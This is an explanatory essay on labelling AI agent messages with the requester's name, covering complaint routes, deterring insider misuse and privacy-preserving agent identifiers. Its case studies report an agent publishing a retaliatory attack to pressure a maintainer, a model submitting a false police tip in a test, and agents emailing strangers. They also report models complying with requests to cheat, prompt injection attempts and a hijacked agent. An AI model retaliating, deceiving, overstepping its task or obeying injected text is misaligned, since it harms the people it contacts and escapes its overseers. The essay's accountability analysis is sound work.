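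The documents described agents' capabilities much more clearly than the ways people could respond to agents' actions. Forty clearly described the agent's tools, and 37 clearly described records of its actions. Only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action. Only one clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about designing contestable AI in general, not about an agent. Another 28 partly described a way to challenge an action, 31 were unclear about whether one existed, and three showed that there was none.

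Thirty documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect people who never used them, but they rarely explained how those people could object.

These counts don't show that only one agent in 63 has a complaints process. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of detail about how agents run, and most were research papers, where there is little reason to describe a help desk. They report no check by a second coder. A company may also handle complaints well through support staff the documents don't mention. But a route that isn't public is hard for someone outside the company to use. Norwood's clerk, for example, can't look through the company's internal procedures to find out whom to call.

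### MJ Rathbun and an operator nobody could find

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published an attack on him of about 1,100 words. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

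The agent ran on OpenClaw, and Shambaugh didn't know whose it was. He compiled a record of its GitHub activity using instructions from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The agent had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in.

Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. But the record couldn't show what its operator had told it beforehand. The operator might have instructed it to retaliate against anyone who stood in its way, or the agent might have begun with harmless instructions and rewritten its own goals.

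People could easily contact the agent, which answered comments on GitHub, but they learned little from it about the operator. In one comment, the agent wrote that only after the attack had it received guidance not to waste effort arguing with maintainers. It attributed both this guidance and its deployment to "MJ", its own name. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against relying on it.

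Some people tried to influence the agent directly. Kim Bruning, who commented on Shambaugh's post, reported many prompt injection attempts on the agent's GitHub pages, along with a text string intended to make Claude models refuse to continue.

Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. He wanted the history of SOUL.md, a file of instructions that shape an OpenClaw agent's character. Because anyone could claim to own the agent, he asked the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. About a week after the attack, nobody had come forward, and the agent was still blogging and offering code to other projects. The operator came forward later, as a follow-up post on The Shamblog describes.

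A visible and verified name would have saved Shambaugh this search. The invoker was probably also the owner, who could have switched the agent off, taken down the post and shown him the file. But an owner who was asleep or not paying attention could not have prevented the attack, and one who ordered it would have had little reason to help. In that case the name would have been more useful in a complaint to GitHub, which could suspend the agent's account, or in a legal claim.

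### AI Village and complaints to the wrong company

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received an unsolicited email thanking him for his work. The sender was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It was part of AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, which had given its agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness". Pike responded with a furious post on Bluesky.

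The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode from the project's public logs. The agent found Pike's address in the record of a code change on GitHub. It took several sessions, spanning about six minutes in the logs, to fill in and send the email. It had already thanked the programming-language designers Anders Hejlsberg, at 10:14 am, and Guido van Rossum, at 10:28. It emailed Pike at 10:43, then began looking for a fourth recipient.

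The email gave the model's name, the project's name and web page, and a notice that the sender was an AI system whose conversations were public, but it didn't name anyone at Sage. Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic, the model's vendor, would send such an email. Anthropic hadn't set the goal and had nothing to do with running the experiment, but it drew some of the anger because its name was the most prominent on the message.

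Complaints reached the right people anyway. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied publicly to Willison's article. The team had changed the agents' prompt and messaged them to tell them not to send unsolicited email. Sage knew about the task, could correct its agents and was willing to answer, but Pike had already received the email. The complaints also came from a famous programmer and a well-known blogger, and a less prominent recipient might have had more trouble getting a reply.

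A line such as "Goal set by [name] at Sage", with an address for complaints, would have spared Anthropic some of the blame. It would have helped Pike less, because he had already received the email. A complaint about a single unwanted message mainly protects whoever would have received the next one. For a complaint to spare Pike, Hejlsberg would have had to read his own email and object, and Sage would have had to act, all within 29 minutes.

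Earlier complaints might have helped more. In November, AI Village reported that its Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most containing factual errors or possibly lies. Binksmith later acknowledged the team probably should have changed the prompt when the agents started emailing organisations. A contact line on those emails might have drawn complaints that led the team to change it. There would probably have been few complaints, though, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

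Willison's main objection was that agents should not email strangers without human review. A contact line wouldn't resolve that objection, because Pike would still have had to spend time on a message that no person had decided to send him.

### The Philadelphia tip and its empty contact fields

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the perpetrator. It also asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but left the form's name and contact fields empty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

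Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made the incident public in October. The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model may have left the contact fields blank because of the ban on entering personal data. If so, a sensible precaution also removed any way to trace the tip.

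The police system flagged the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the submission. The police say the company notified them on 7 October, but Bot Mutiny points out that a note in Anthropic's report says 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and demanded stronger safeguards, in a statement quoted by ABC News. Anthropic judged that this and the other incidents in its report had "minimal real-world impact". It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

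If the tip had named Anthropic and given a working address, the police could have discarded it and alerted the company in July. But the tip went to spam, so they might not have noticed the address. The address would have mattered more if an officer had believed the tip and tried to find the witness, because the form gave no way to do so.

A team that monitored an address around the clock would have been a better contact than the person who started the test, because the team could have looked up the test and stopped it. The tip arrived late on a Saturday evening, and Anthropic took ten weeks to find it, so the person who started the test probably didn't know about the tip either.

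Where the name appears also matters. If the model had typed a researcher's name into the form's "name" field, the police would have received a false tip that appeared to come from a real witness. The label would have needed to describe the person's role, as in "Automated test by Anthropic, not a witness". The web standard's "From" field could have carried a contact address without this confusion, but the website's technical staff would have been more likely than a detective to see it.

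### When the invoker is the wrong person to ask

These cases support an objection to naming the invoker as a contact. The recipient is most likely to need help when the invoker is malicious, absent or unaware of what the agent did.

If the person is honest, lack of awareness is the least serious of these problems. Lee would realize from Marta's surprise that something had gone wrong, and Marta could then ask the IT department to investigate. An Anthropic researcher who got a call from the police in July could have done much the same.

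A named person's absence is harder to work around. Marta may be on a plane at 4 pm, and Tom left the company in June, though his weekly routine still runs. Naming them would at least tell Lee which team to try, but Lee would need to reach someone else to get an answer that day.

Contacting a malicious invoker can do harm. If Marta is trying to redirect Norwood's payments, a call from Lee gives her a chance to invent an explanation or delete evidence. Lee should take serious suspicions to a manager or the security team without asking Marta first. Her name is still useful then, because they will know whose requests to examine.

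All three problems call for a second contact who doesn't depend on the invoker. Wikipedia's administrators play this role for bots. For Office Agent, it could be the IT service desk, and the label might read:

> Requested by Marta, Sales. To stop the agent or report a problem, contact the IT service desk and quote message 7306.

The label gives each contact a separate job, so Marta and the service desk are less likely to each leave a question to the other. The desk needs the power to pause the agent, and someone has to be on duty. A mailbox that nobody reads would be worse than no contact, because Lee might wait for an answer.

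The message number lets the desk find the right record without Lee having to explain the whole task. Shi and DiFranzo recommend this kind of identifier and argue that people should be able to challenge an action without seeing the original prompt or using the agent's console. They also want complaints to go to whoever holds the record of the action, not into a general feedback queue.

Companies would have to keep those records long enough for someone to notice the problem. In the Philadelphia case, 81 days passed between the tip and the date the police say they heard about it. Records kept for only 60 days would have been deleted before Anthropic discovered the event. Shi and DiFranzo warn against keeping everything indefinitely, since detailed logs can be used for surveillance. They suggest setting retention periods by type of action and preserving specific records once a dispute begins.

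A second contact might improve Lee's chance of getting an answer in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Marta answers before the deadline 70% of the time and the service desk 60% of the time. If their absences are unrelated and Lee tries both, Lee will get no answer in time 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4), compared with 30% for Marta alone. The improvement would be smaller if both tended to be away at once, such as on the afternoon before a holiday.

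Outside recipients need a second contact even more, because they can't look Marta up or walk over to IT. For them, the label should give an address that outsiders can use and the company monitors. If a message has no contact, a registry linking agents to their owners might help, but Norwood's clerk would have to know it existed.

Lee also needs a rule for when nobody answers. If neither Marta nor the service desk has replied by 5 pm, Lee should leave the old bank details in place and hold any payment to Norwood until someone confirms the change with the supplier.

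## Does naming the invoker deter misuse by insiders?

Deterrence, the third claimed benefit, would work before a message is written, whereas a label can help Lee question a message or complain about it only afterward. If Marta knows that Lee will see her name, she may never ask the agent for a message she couldn't defend.

The company needs deterrence most with insiders, because passwords keep strangers out of Office Agent but don't stop authorized users like Marta.

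### What a shared agent offers a dishonest employee

A shared agent can hide who triggered a message. Someone with a grudge against Dan could have Office Agent post a "summary of customer complaints" that makes him look incompetent.

The agent's name can also give a request more authority. Lee would find a request about bank details odd if it came from Marta, but the same request would look like normal company business if it came from Office Agent, which also sends the accounts department its routine reminders.

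Finally, the agent may have access that the employee lacks, as Claude Tag can when it works with a channel's permissions. Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, calls this "authorization laundering" and gives the example of a product manager who asks the agent to roll back a software release because they can't do it themselves. People join chat channels for convenience, and each new member can use whatever the agent can reach there. Borah works for Akto, which sells security controls for agents.

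Invoker attribution does little to deter misuse of access when nobody but the invoker receives a message. If Marta asks the agent for her colleagues' salaries and it answers only her, nobody else sees her name, so only a log could expose her.

Dishonest employees may also prefer a machine to a human assistant, who might refuse a request like Marta's or ask awkward questions about it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* summarises an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when interacting with a machine as with a person. Dishonest people also preferred to interact with the machine.

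### When misuse stops paying

For the label to deter Marta, she has to know that her name will appear and be unable to remove it. She also has to expect someone to notice it and fear what would happen next. A simple condition combines these requirements. Misuse doesn't pay when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the company catches and punishes her, F is the cost of the punishment to her, and G is what she gains. What matters is the chance Marta believes she faces, which may differ from the real one.

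That chance depends on three events. Someone has to question the message, investigators have to trace it to Marta, and the company has to act. Suppose that she would gain £2,000 and that losing her job would cost her £50,000. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| What the company has | Someone questions the message | Investigators trace it to Marta | The company punishes her | Overall chance | Expected cost to Marta |
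|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log only | 10% | 50% | 60% | 3% | £1,500 |
| Audit log and visible name | 15% | 95% | 60% | 8.6% | £4,275 |

The misuse is profitable for Marta if the company has only the log, but not if her name is on the message, mostly because investigators no longer have to work out who made the request. If the log alone were good enough to trace her 95% of the time, her expected cost would be £2,850, which exceeds her gain. A visible name therefore adds least where the company keeps good records and employees know about them. Marta may never have heard of the audit log, but she would see the label every time she used the agent.

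The label can't deter a large enough theft. If Marta stood to gain £40,000, a 60% chance of punishment would cost her only £30,000 on average, even if someone was certain to question the message and trace it to her. The label also can't deter anyone through fear of punishment if the company never punishes anyone.

*Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2015) distinguishes deterrence theory, which concerns how severe, swift and certain a punishment is, from accountability theory. Accountability theory holds that people behave better when they expect to have to explain themselves, because they care about their self-image and other people's approval. This can work without any punishment. Marta might drop a request simply because she can't think how she would explain it to Lee.

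### OpenAI's proposal for traceable agents

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, made an early case for using attribution to deter misuse of agents. Attribution may deter harm that nobody can otherwise prevent. For example, a criminal may decide against using an agent to scam a stranger if the victim or the police could probably trace the agent to its user.

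One proposal would give each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, containing information about the agent's user. Before a transaction involving money or private data, the other party could demand this identifier and refuse to continue without it.

Shavit and colleagues thought that identification should perhaps stay optional, with anonymity allowed in many circumstances, so that it didn't become a tool of surveillance. They expected criminals to try hard to fake the identifiers. They also pointed out that some victims never deal with the agent, such as when a hacker uses one to break into someone's computer. They left open who would verify the identifiers, but mentioned the authorities that issue website certificates as a possible model.

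A company has an easier task because it already knows who its employees are and can make them log in. But it can't make identification entirely optional, since an employee with something to hide would opt out. The rule for high-stakes transactions fits Lee's case better. The accounts department could refuse any agent's request to change bank details unless it named a verified requester.

Later work, such as South's white paper, the two Internet-Drafts from 2026 and Arbel and colleagues' legal argument, mostly dealt with how to verify names and whom to hold responsible. None of it measured whether people behave better when others can identify them. The closest evidence comes from studies of employees who open records without a work reason.

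### Showing employees that the system knows who they are

Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2013), in *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, tested four features that might make people feel accountable: signs that the system could identify them, that it logged their actions, that someone audited the logs, and that other people were online. The features substantially reduced people's stated intentions to break access rules. But the participants were students, who read descriptions of the features and had to imagine how they would look.

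The 2015 study surveyed real employees and showed them pictures of a system they worked with. Vance and colleagues invited 1,190 users of a private university's student records system, and 318 completed the survey. Each participant read a story about an employee who broke the rules. In one, Ethan looks up the record of a student he knows because he is curious how the student is doing. In another, Tom gives a woman her husband's transcript so that she can meet an application deadline for him.

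Participants then saw four versions of the system's login screen. For each one, they rated how accountable they would feel and how likely they would be to do what the employee in the story did. Some versions displayed the participant's own photo, name, employee number, job title and department.

Seeing these details raised people's sense of accountability by 0.79 points on a scale with a range of 18, or 4.4%. Signs of monitoring raised it by 6.7%, and signs that someone would evaluate their behaviour by 6.2%. Showing who else was online had the smallest effect, at 1.8%. All four together raised it by 19%.

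Vance and colleagues also found that each extra point of accountability reduced the intention to break the rules by 0.187 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They call this a very large effect, but only after multiplying it by the whole range of changes in accountability. The personal details raised accountability by a much smaller amount, 0.79 points, which gives a reduction of about 0.15 points out of 10 (0.79 × 0.187).

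This suggests that a name by itself has a slight effect, and that a company would gain more by also showing employees that someone reviews what they do. Invoker attribution might work better than the login screen did, because it shows Marta's name to Lee, while the screen showed employees only their own details. However, the study measured what people said they would do, and its stories were about favours and curiosity, so it provides no evidence about theft.

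*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* supports the other half of the argument. It reports a survey at a large Taiwanese medical centre that drew 303 responses. Employees who thought punishment was more certain or more severe were more likely to say they would follow the privacy rules. This survey also measured intentions, not what employees actually did.

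### Telling hospital staff that someone noticed

The best evidence about actual behaviour comes from *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022). Over seven months in 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre detected 444 employees opening the records of patients they weren't treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night they were detected, telling them that it had identified them as having opened a record with no known work purpose and that this violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 received no email.

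Only four of the employees who got the email (2%) repeated the violation during the trial, compared with 90 of those who didn't get it (40%). Those 90 committed another 326 violations, nearly all involving the patient whose record they had opened the first time. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

Jiang and colleagues write that the hospital chose the recipients at random, yet they call the trial nonrandomised. Still, small differences between the groups could hardly explain a gap between 2% and 40%. One of the three researchers also worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

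Of the employees who received no email, 40% reoffended, even though the hospital's system was already recording which employee opened which record. A log seems to deter people poorly when nobody appears to read it, which supports showing names to recipients as well as logging them.

The label is still a weaker signal than the email. Marta would know from the label that Lee can see her name, whereas employees learned from the email that someone had looked and objected. After a few hundred messages that nobody questioned, Marta might ignore the label, much as hospital staff ignored the log. Lee could counteract this by occasionally asking people about their requests, including ordinary ones.

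The email may also have worked partly by teaching staff the rule or making them expect discipline. It prevented only repeat offences, but someone who redirects a supplier's payments may need to do it just once, so the company would have to deter the first attempt.

### Cheating through a machine

People may behave worse when they delegate to AI, which would give a company more misuse to deter. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling game. Participants watched ten rolls and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

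In the first study, 597 people either reported the numbers themselves or left the reporting to a simple program. The proportion who were honest depended on how they gave the program its instructions:

| How participants reported the rolls | Proportion who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
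| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The less explicitly people had to ask for a lie, the more of them cheated. Writing "if the roll is 1, report 6" is plainly ordering a lie, but turning a dial towards profit lets people leave the details to the program. Results were very similar among people who chose to delegate in a second study, where delegation was optional.

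Employees give agents like Office Agent written requests, so the third study is closer to Marta's situation. In it, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for an AI model. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for models. When the instructions called for maximum cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. About half of the human agents refused, although complying paid more.

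All four models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may refuse more often. But a company that replaces a human assistant with an agent may still lose someone who would have refused Marta's request.

Invoker attribution might make up for some of that loss. The experiments can't show this, because Köbis and colleagues never varied whether anyone else would see the participant's name. The experiments do suggest that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

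Their dial also suggests a weakness in showing only a name. Suppose Marta tells Office Agent, "Get Norwood to sign by Friday, whatever it takes", and the agent sends Norwood a false claim about a rival bid. The label would correctly name her, but she could say that she never asked for a lie. If recipients inside the company could also read her request, as they can when a Claude Tag user forks a thread, she would have less of an excuse. Some people would then make their requests vaguer.

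Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. In the experiments reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants could secretly let a language model make their decisions in social games. They often did, but average payoffs were about the same as when everyone knew they were dealing with a human (0.71 versus 0.69 on the study's index).

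### People who want their names on it

Deterrence depends on people being ashamed or afraid to have their names on what they did. Research on online abuse shows that they aren't always. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German website. Signers had to give the site a name and address, but they could choose whether the public saw their name. About a fifth of the comments contained at least one insult, swearword or expression of disgust.

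People who showed their names were slightly more aggressive than those who hid them. The difference was only about 2% on the study's scale, but supporters of real-name rules would expect the opposite. The gap was larger on controversial petitions and those connected with a public scandal. Rost and colleagues argue that these commenters believed they were defending a moral standard, so they had no reason to hide, and that a real name made their criticism more credible.

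The commenters chose whether to show their names, so we can't infer from this what happens when a company imposes names on everybody. People who already felt strongly may have been more willing to sign. The site also knew who the anonymous commenters were, which might have restrained them. Rost and colleagues cite other research in which the effect of compulsory names varied between groups of users, for example by how often they commented.

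The finding still matters for some workplace misuse. An employee who believes Norwood cheats its customers might have Office Agent send an angry message to everyone in the company and be proud to see "Requested by" above their name. A label is more likely to stop someone who knows the request is wrong.

### Stolen accounts and distant punishments

A dishonest employee could also use Dan's unlocked laptop to make the request from his account. The label would then read "Requested by Dan", so investigators would start with him, and the culprit would be safer than if the message had carried no name.

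Outsiders can also misuse an agent through an insider's account. In the guide *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, warns that the most dangerous outside attacks often take over the account of someone with legitimate access. The threat of punishment does little to deter an attacker the company can't identify or reach.

Stolen accounts also give guilty employees an excuse. Marta could claim that someone else had used her login, or that the agent had been hijacked by a prompt injection in a forged email, and the company might be unable to disprove it. If this excuse reduced the chance of punishment in the invented example from 60% to 20%, Marta's expected cost would fall from £4,275 to £1,425 even with her name on the message, and the misuse would be profitable again.

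A company can limit this by asking people to log in again before a sensitive request. It can also notify them privately whenever the agent sends a message requested from their account. Dan would then learn within minutes that someone had used his account, and Marta would find it harder to claim a week later that she hadn't known.

Other insiders don't expect to face consequences. A director may assume that nobody will challenge them, and an employee who is leaving on Friday has little to lose at work. Punishment can also be slow. Clinton cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report which found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. A visible name could shorten the search for the person responsible, but the company would still have to investigate and decide what to do.

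### Grok and the employee behind the instructions

The label also doesn't identify anyone who changes how the agent responds to other people's requests. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began replying to unrelated questions on the social network X with posts about "white genocide" in South Africa.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each user's question, in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat. The change, made at about 3:15 am Pacific time, directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI attributed the change to an employee, according to Newsday (2025), and CNN reported that the company called this person a "rogue employee" without naming them.

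A label naming the invoker would have named the wrong people. Each user who asked Grok a question had given the latest instruction, so "Requested by" would have shown that user's name, even though they had asked about something else. It would not have named the employee, who influenced all of the posts without requesting any of them.

To deter this kind of misuse, a company needs a record of each change to the agent's instructions and who made it. If someone at Marta's company edited Office Agent's instructions to favour a particular supplier, Lee would learn more from a line such as "Instructions last changed by [name], 3:15 am today" than from Marta's name.

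Even a record of changes may not deter insiders. If xAI's account is right, the company traced the change to an employee afterwards, so the prospect of discovery hadn't stopped them. In an earlier incident, in February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that the company publicly blamed someone who had previously worked at OpenAI. This didn't prevent another unauthorised change three months later. Both explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming individuals.

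xAI's promised remedies relied mostly on prevention and detection. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying its existing review process "was circumvented", so xAI said it would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It would also publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see what changed, but not necessarily who changed it.

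### Stopping the action instead

GitHub has a rule that prevents insiders from acting as independent reviewers of code they asked Copilot to write, whether or not they fear discovery. Many software teams require someone other than the author to approve a pull request. Copilot counts as the author of the code it writes, so without the rule, an employee could request any change, approve it as the reviewer, and get it into the company's software alone.

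GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes a rule that closes this gap. If a project requires approvals, the user's own approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count towards the required number, and another reviewer has to approve it. An earlier version of the page explicitly applied the rule to the person who had asked Copilot to create the pull request.

To enforce such a rule, the software needs the requester's verified name, just as a label would, but it doesn't have to show that name to anyone. The rule also works on people who don't care about their reputation. It fails if two employees conspire or if one employee controls a second account.

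Governments use the same idea for more serious secrets. Vance and colleagues recount that the US National Security Agency introduced a "two-man rule" for sensitive information after Edward Snowden used his access as a system administrator to leak an estimated 1.7 million classified documents. They also point out that restrictions like this slow down everyone who needs the information for legitimate work.

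Another way to prevent misuse is to check the requester's own permissions before the agent acts. GitHub says Copilot responds to comments on a pull request only if the commenter has permission to change the project's code. Anthropic has described a check for Claude Tag that would allow an action only if both the channel's permissions and the requester's covered it. Borah wrote in August 2026 that the company had not yet released this check. It would stop a product manager who can't reverse a software release from getting the agent to do it.

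In the earlier example of 1,000 bank-change requests, restricting Office Agent to bank changes requested by procurement staff would block all 14 improper requests from other departments, whether or not the people making them feared discovery. It would also block 49 proper requests, including some like Marta's, and those employees would have to ask a procurement colleague to make the request.

The other six improper requests came from procurement staff, who would pass the check. *Deterring Unauthorized Access by Insiders* describes this as the basic limit of giving people only the access they need, because it can't stop them from abusing that access. The company could require a second person to approve every bank change, which would stop most of the six. Deterrence would still be useful against a procurement employee who hoped the second person wouldn't look closely.

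Approval by another person can also catch actions that no employee requested, where there is nobody to deter. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated technical failures. After the company moved it to a newer model in November 2025, the agent found the cause of a fault while no human was present. It then asked a second agent to write a fix, without being told to. A person reviewed the code before it went live.

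But no company will make a second person approve every chat message. A permission check wouldn't stop an unflattering summary of Dan's work or a misleading reminder to accounts either, because the people sending them may use the agent for that sort of message every day. Naming the invoker may be the only restraint practical enough to apply to every message.

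## The costs of naming people and the alternatives to it

Putting a name on every agent message also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warns that reducing anonymity, or merely threatening to, could endanger people's safety, hinder whistleblowing and discourage new ideas. The paper bases this on older research about the internet, because agents that identify their users are too new for there to be much evidence about them.

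### Complaints and confidential work

Suppose Amir, a warehouse worker, asks Office Agent to tell the site manager that pallets are blocking a fire exit. The message arrives with the line "Requested by Amir, Warehouse". The manager, who put the pallets there, starts giving Amir fewer shifts.

The label can deter Amir more easily than it deters a thief. Amir gains little personally from a clear fire exit, so even a small risk to his income may keep him quiet.

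Office Agent could send unnamed reports only to a complaints desk, whose staff would check each claim before anyone acted on it. This would be safer than letting people hide their names whenever they complain, which would also let an employee with a grudge use the agent to spread stories about Dan. The staff would keep Amir's name so that they could ask him questions, but the site manager would not be able to look him up in the audit log. The agent should explain this before Amir sends anything, since he may stay silent if he thinks his name could come out.

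Labels can also reveal confidential work. Nadia, who investigates misconduct for the company, asks Office Agent to get Dan's last six expense claims from accounts. The message gives no reason, but Lee in accounts sees "Requested by Nadia, Internal Investigations" and can guess that Dan is under investigation.

Nadia would have revealed as much by emailing Lee herself. But an automatic label takes away her option of asking through someone whose name means nothing to Lee. The company could restore that option with a label such as "Requested by Finance, reference 5120", as long as Finance has agreed to make the request for her and the service desk can confirm the reference. Inventing a department would be a mistake, because Lee would stop trusting labels after discovering one false name.

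### Angry outsiders and curious managers

When an AI Village agent sent Rob Pike an unwanted thank-you email, some of the public anger was directed at Anthropic, a large company that could cope with it. If the email had named the person at Sage who set the agents' goal, much of that anger would have been directed at them alone. Someone might also have doxxed them by publishing their home address or phone number.

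A company can avoid most of this risk by giving outsiders its own name and a working contact instead of employees' names. A private individual who runs an agent at home, as the operator of MJ Rathbun apparently did, has no organisation's name to use.

Labels would let people inside the company count how often a colleague uses the agent, and people already tend to think less of colleagues who use AI. Marta's manager could search the chat system for "Requested by Marta", find 40 messages from last month and decide that she isn't doing her own work.

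*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes similar risks outside the workplace. Businesses could rank people using information attached to their agents, then unfairly deny services to some of them. They could also record where an agent's identifier appears, much as cookies track people across websites.

Even if the label were hidden, a determined manager might be able to get the same count from the company's logs, but showing it would let Marta's colleagues make the count too. The company could leave labels out of search results and prohibit managers from using them in staff appraisals. Labels appear only on messages that reach somebody else, so they wouldn't reveal the questions Marta asks the agent privately, which may be the ones she would least like her manager to read.

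### Blame for something Marta didn't write

A label can also direct blame at someone who didn't write the message and couldn't have foreseen it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. Here, the person takes the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and they stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how automation had left them unprepared.

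Marta could end up in a similar position. Suppose she asks Office Agent to summarise her inbox, a forged email from "Norwood" takes over the agent, and Lee sends £30,000 to a thief. Investigators who start with "Requested by Marta" may look no further than her. But the IT department let one agent both read email from outsiders and write to accounts, and Marta may not have known about that decision.

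More careful wording, such as "Sent during a task that Marta started", would reduce this risk. Investigators also need evidence other than the label. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest that an agent's ID shouldn't be the only evidence in an investigation, because innocent users may lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed. Chan and colleagues (2025) add that the employee may share responsibility with the company and with managers who review the agent's actions.

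Removing the label might even make things worse for Marta. Investigators could still find her name in the logs, but Lee would have no reason to call her at 4 pm, when she could explain that she had only asked for a summary. She might not hear about the message until after the money had gone.

### Identifiers that keep the name private but traceable

Some researchers want a system for AI agents similar to car number plates, which let the police find a car's owner without showing the owner's name to every other driver.

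The 2024 proposal would give an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session. An ID consists of a unique identifier, such as "office-agent:5120", and facts about the instance, called attributes. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a description of the system, a record of incidents involving it, and links to any instances that it created or that created it.

They explain how those links could expose a phone scam. In their example, a user's agent creates several other agents and tells each one to make fraudulent calls. The phone company records the ID of each calling agent. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and ask the company that runs it to identify the user, with a warrant if necessary. The police might also identify the user by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs may only save time. The scammer could avoid the system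 by using agents without IDs, unless the phone company refused to connect them.

The recipient's software would need to check that nobody had altered the ID in transit, that the stated issuer had issued it, and that it belonged to this agent. Otherwise an attacker could copy Office Agent's ID onto a different agent. Even if the ID were genuine, its reliability would depend on the organisation that issued it.

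Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate to attach a user's identity only when the stakes are high, and perhaps to show it only to government authorities. They consider IDs most useful when an agent makes large payments or contacts people. Lee's message goes to a person and could redirect large payments, so it is a good candidate for an ID. For now, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials in which services still accept agents without IDs. OpenAI's 2023 white paper also leaned towards keeping identification optional.

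Leaving out the name doesn't guarantee privacy. If an incident record shows that an instance wrote to accounts at 3.10 pm, a colleague who remembers what Marta was doing then could identify her. The company running the agent may also keep a database that links identifiers to user accounts, and hackers could steal that database or a government could demand it. According to the 2025 paper, leaked activity records could also show attackers which users are worth targeting and which websites their agents visit. The attackers could then plant instructions on those websites.

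In that paper, Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for verifying a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent. They stress that the link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. They do not specify who could ask for a name or on what grounds.

### From registration to a trace request

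Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more specific design from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and other organisations. They were interested partly because OpenAI's agents had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators eventually traced the attack to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues worry that future attacks could be harder to trace.

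The design uses a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", or PPID. In login standards, "pairwise" means that each recipient sees a different identifier for the same party, so two recipients can't compare records to track it. For Office Agent, the process might work like this:

1. The company registers Office Agent with an independent registry and links it to a principal, the person or company legally responsible for it.
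2. The registry issues a PPID, which reveals nothing about the principal by itself.
3. The company files an "agent profile", which lists the principal, the agent's underlying models and the tests they have undergone, what the agent may do, and who authorised it. The profile can also describe the agent's purpose.
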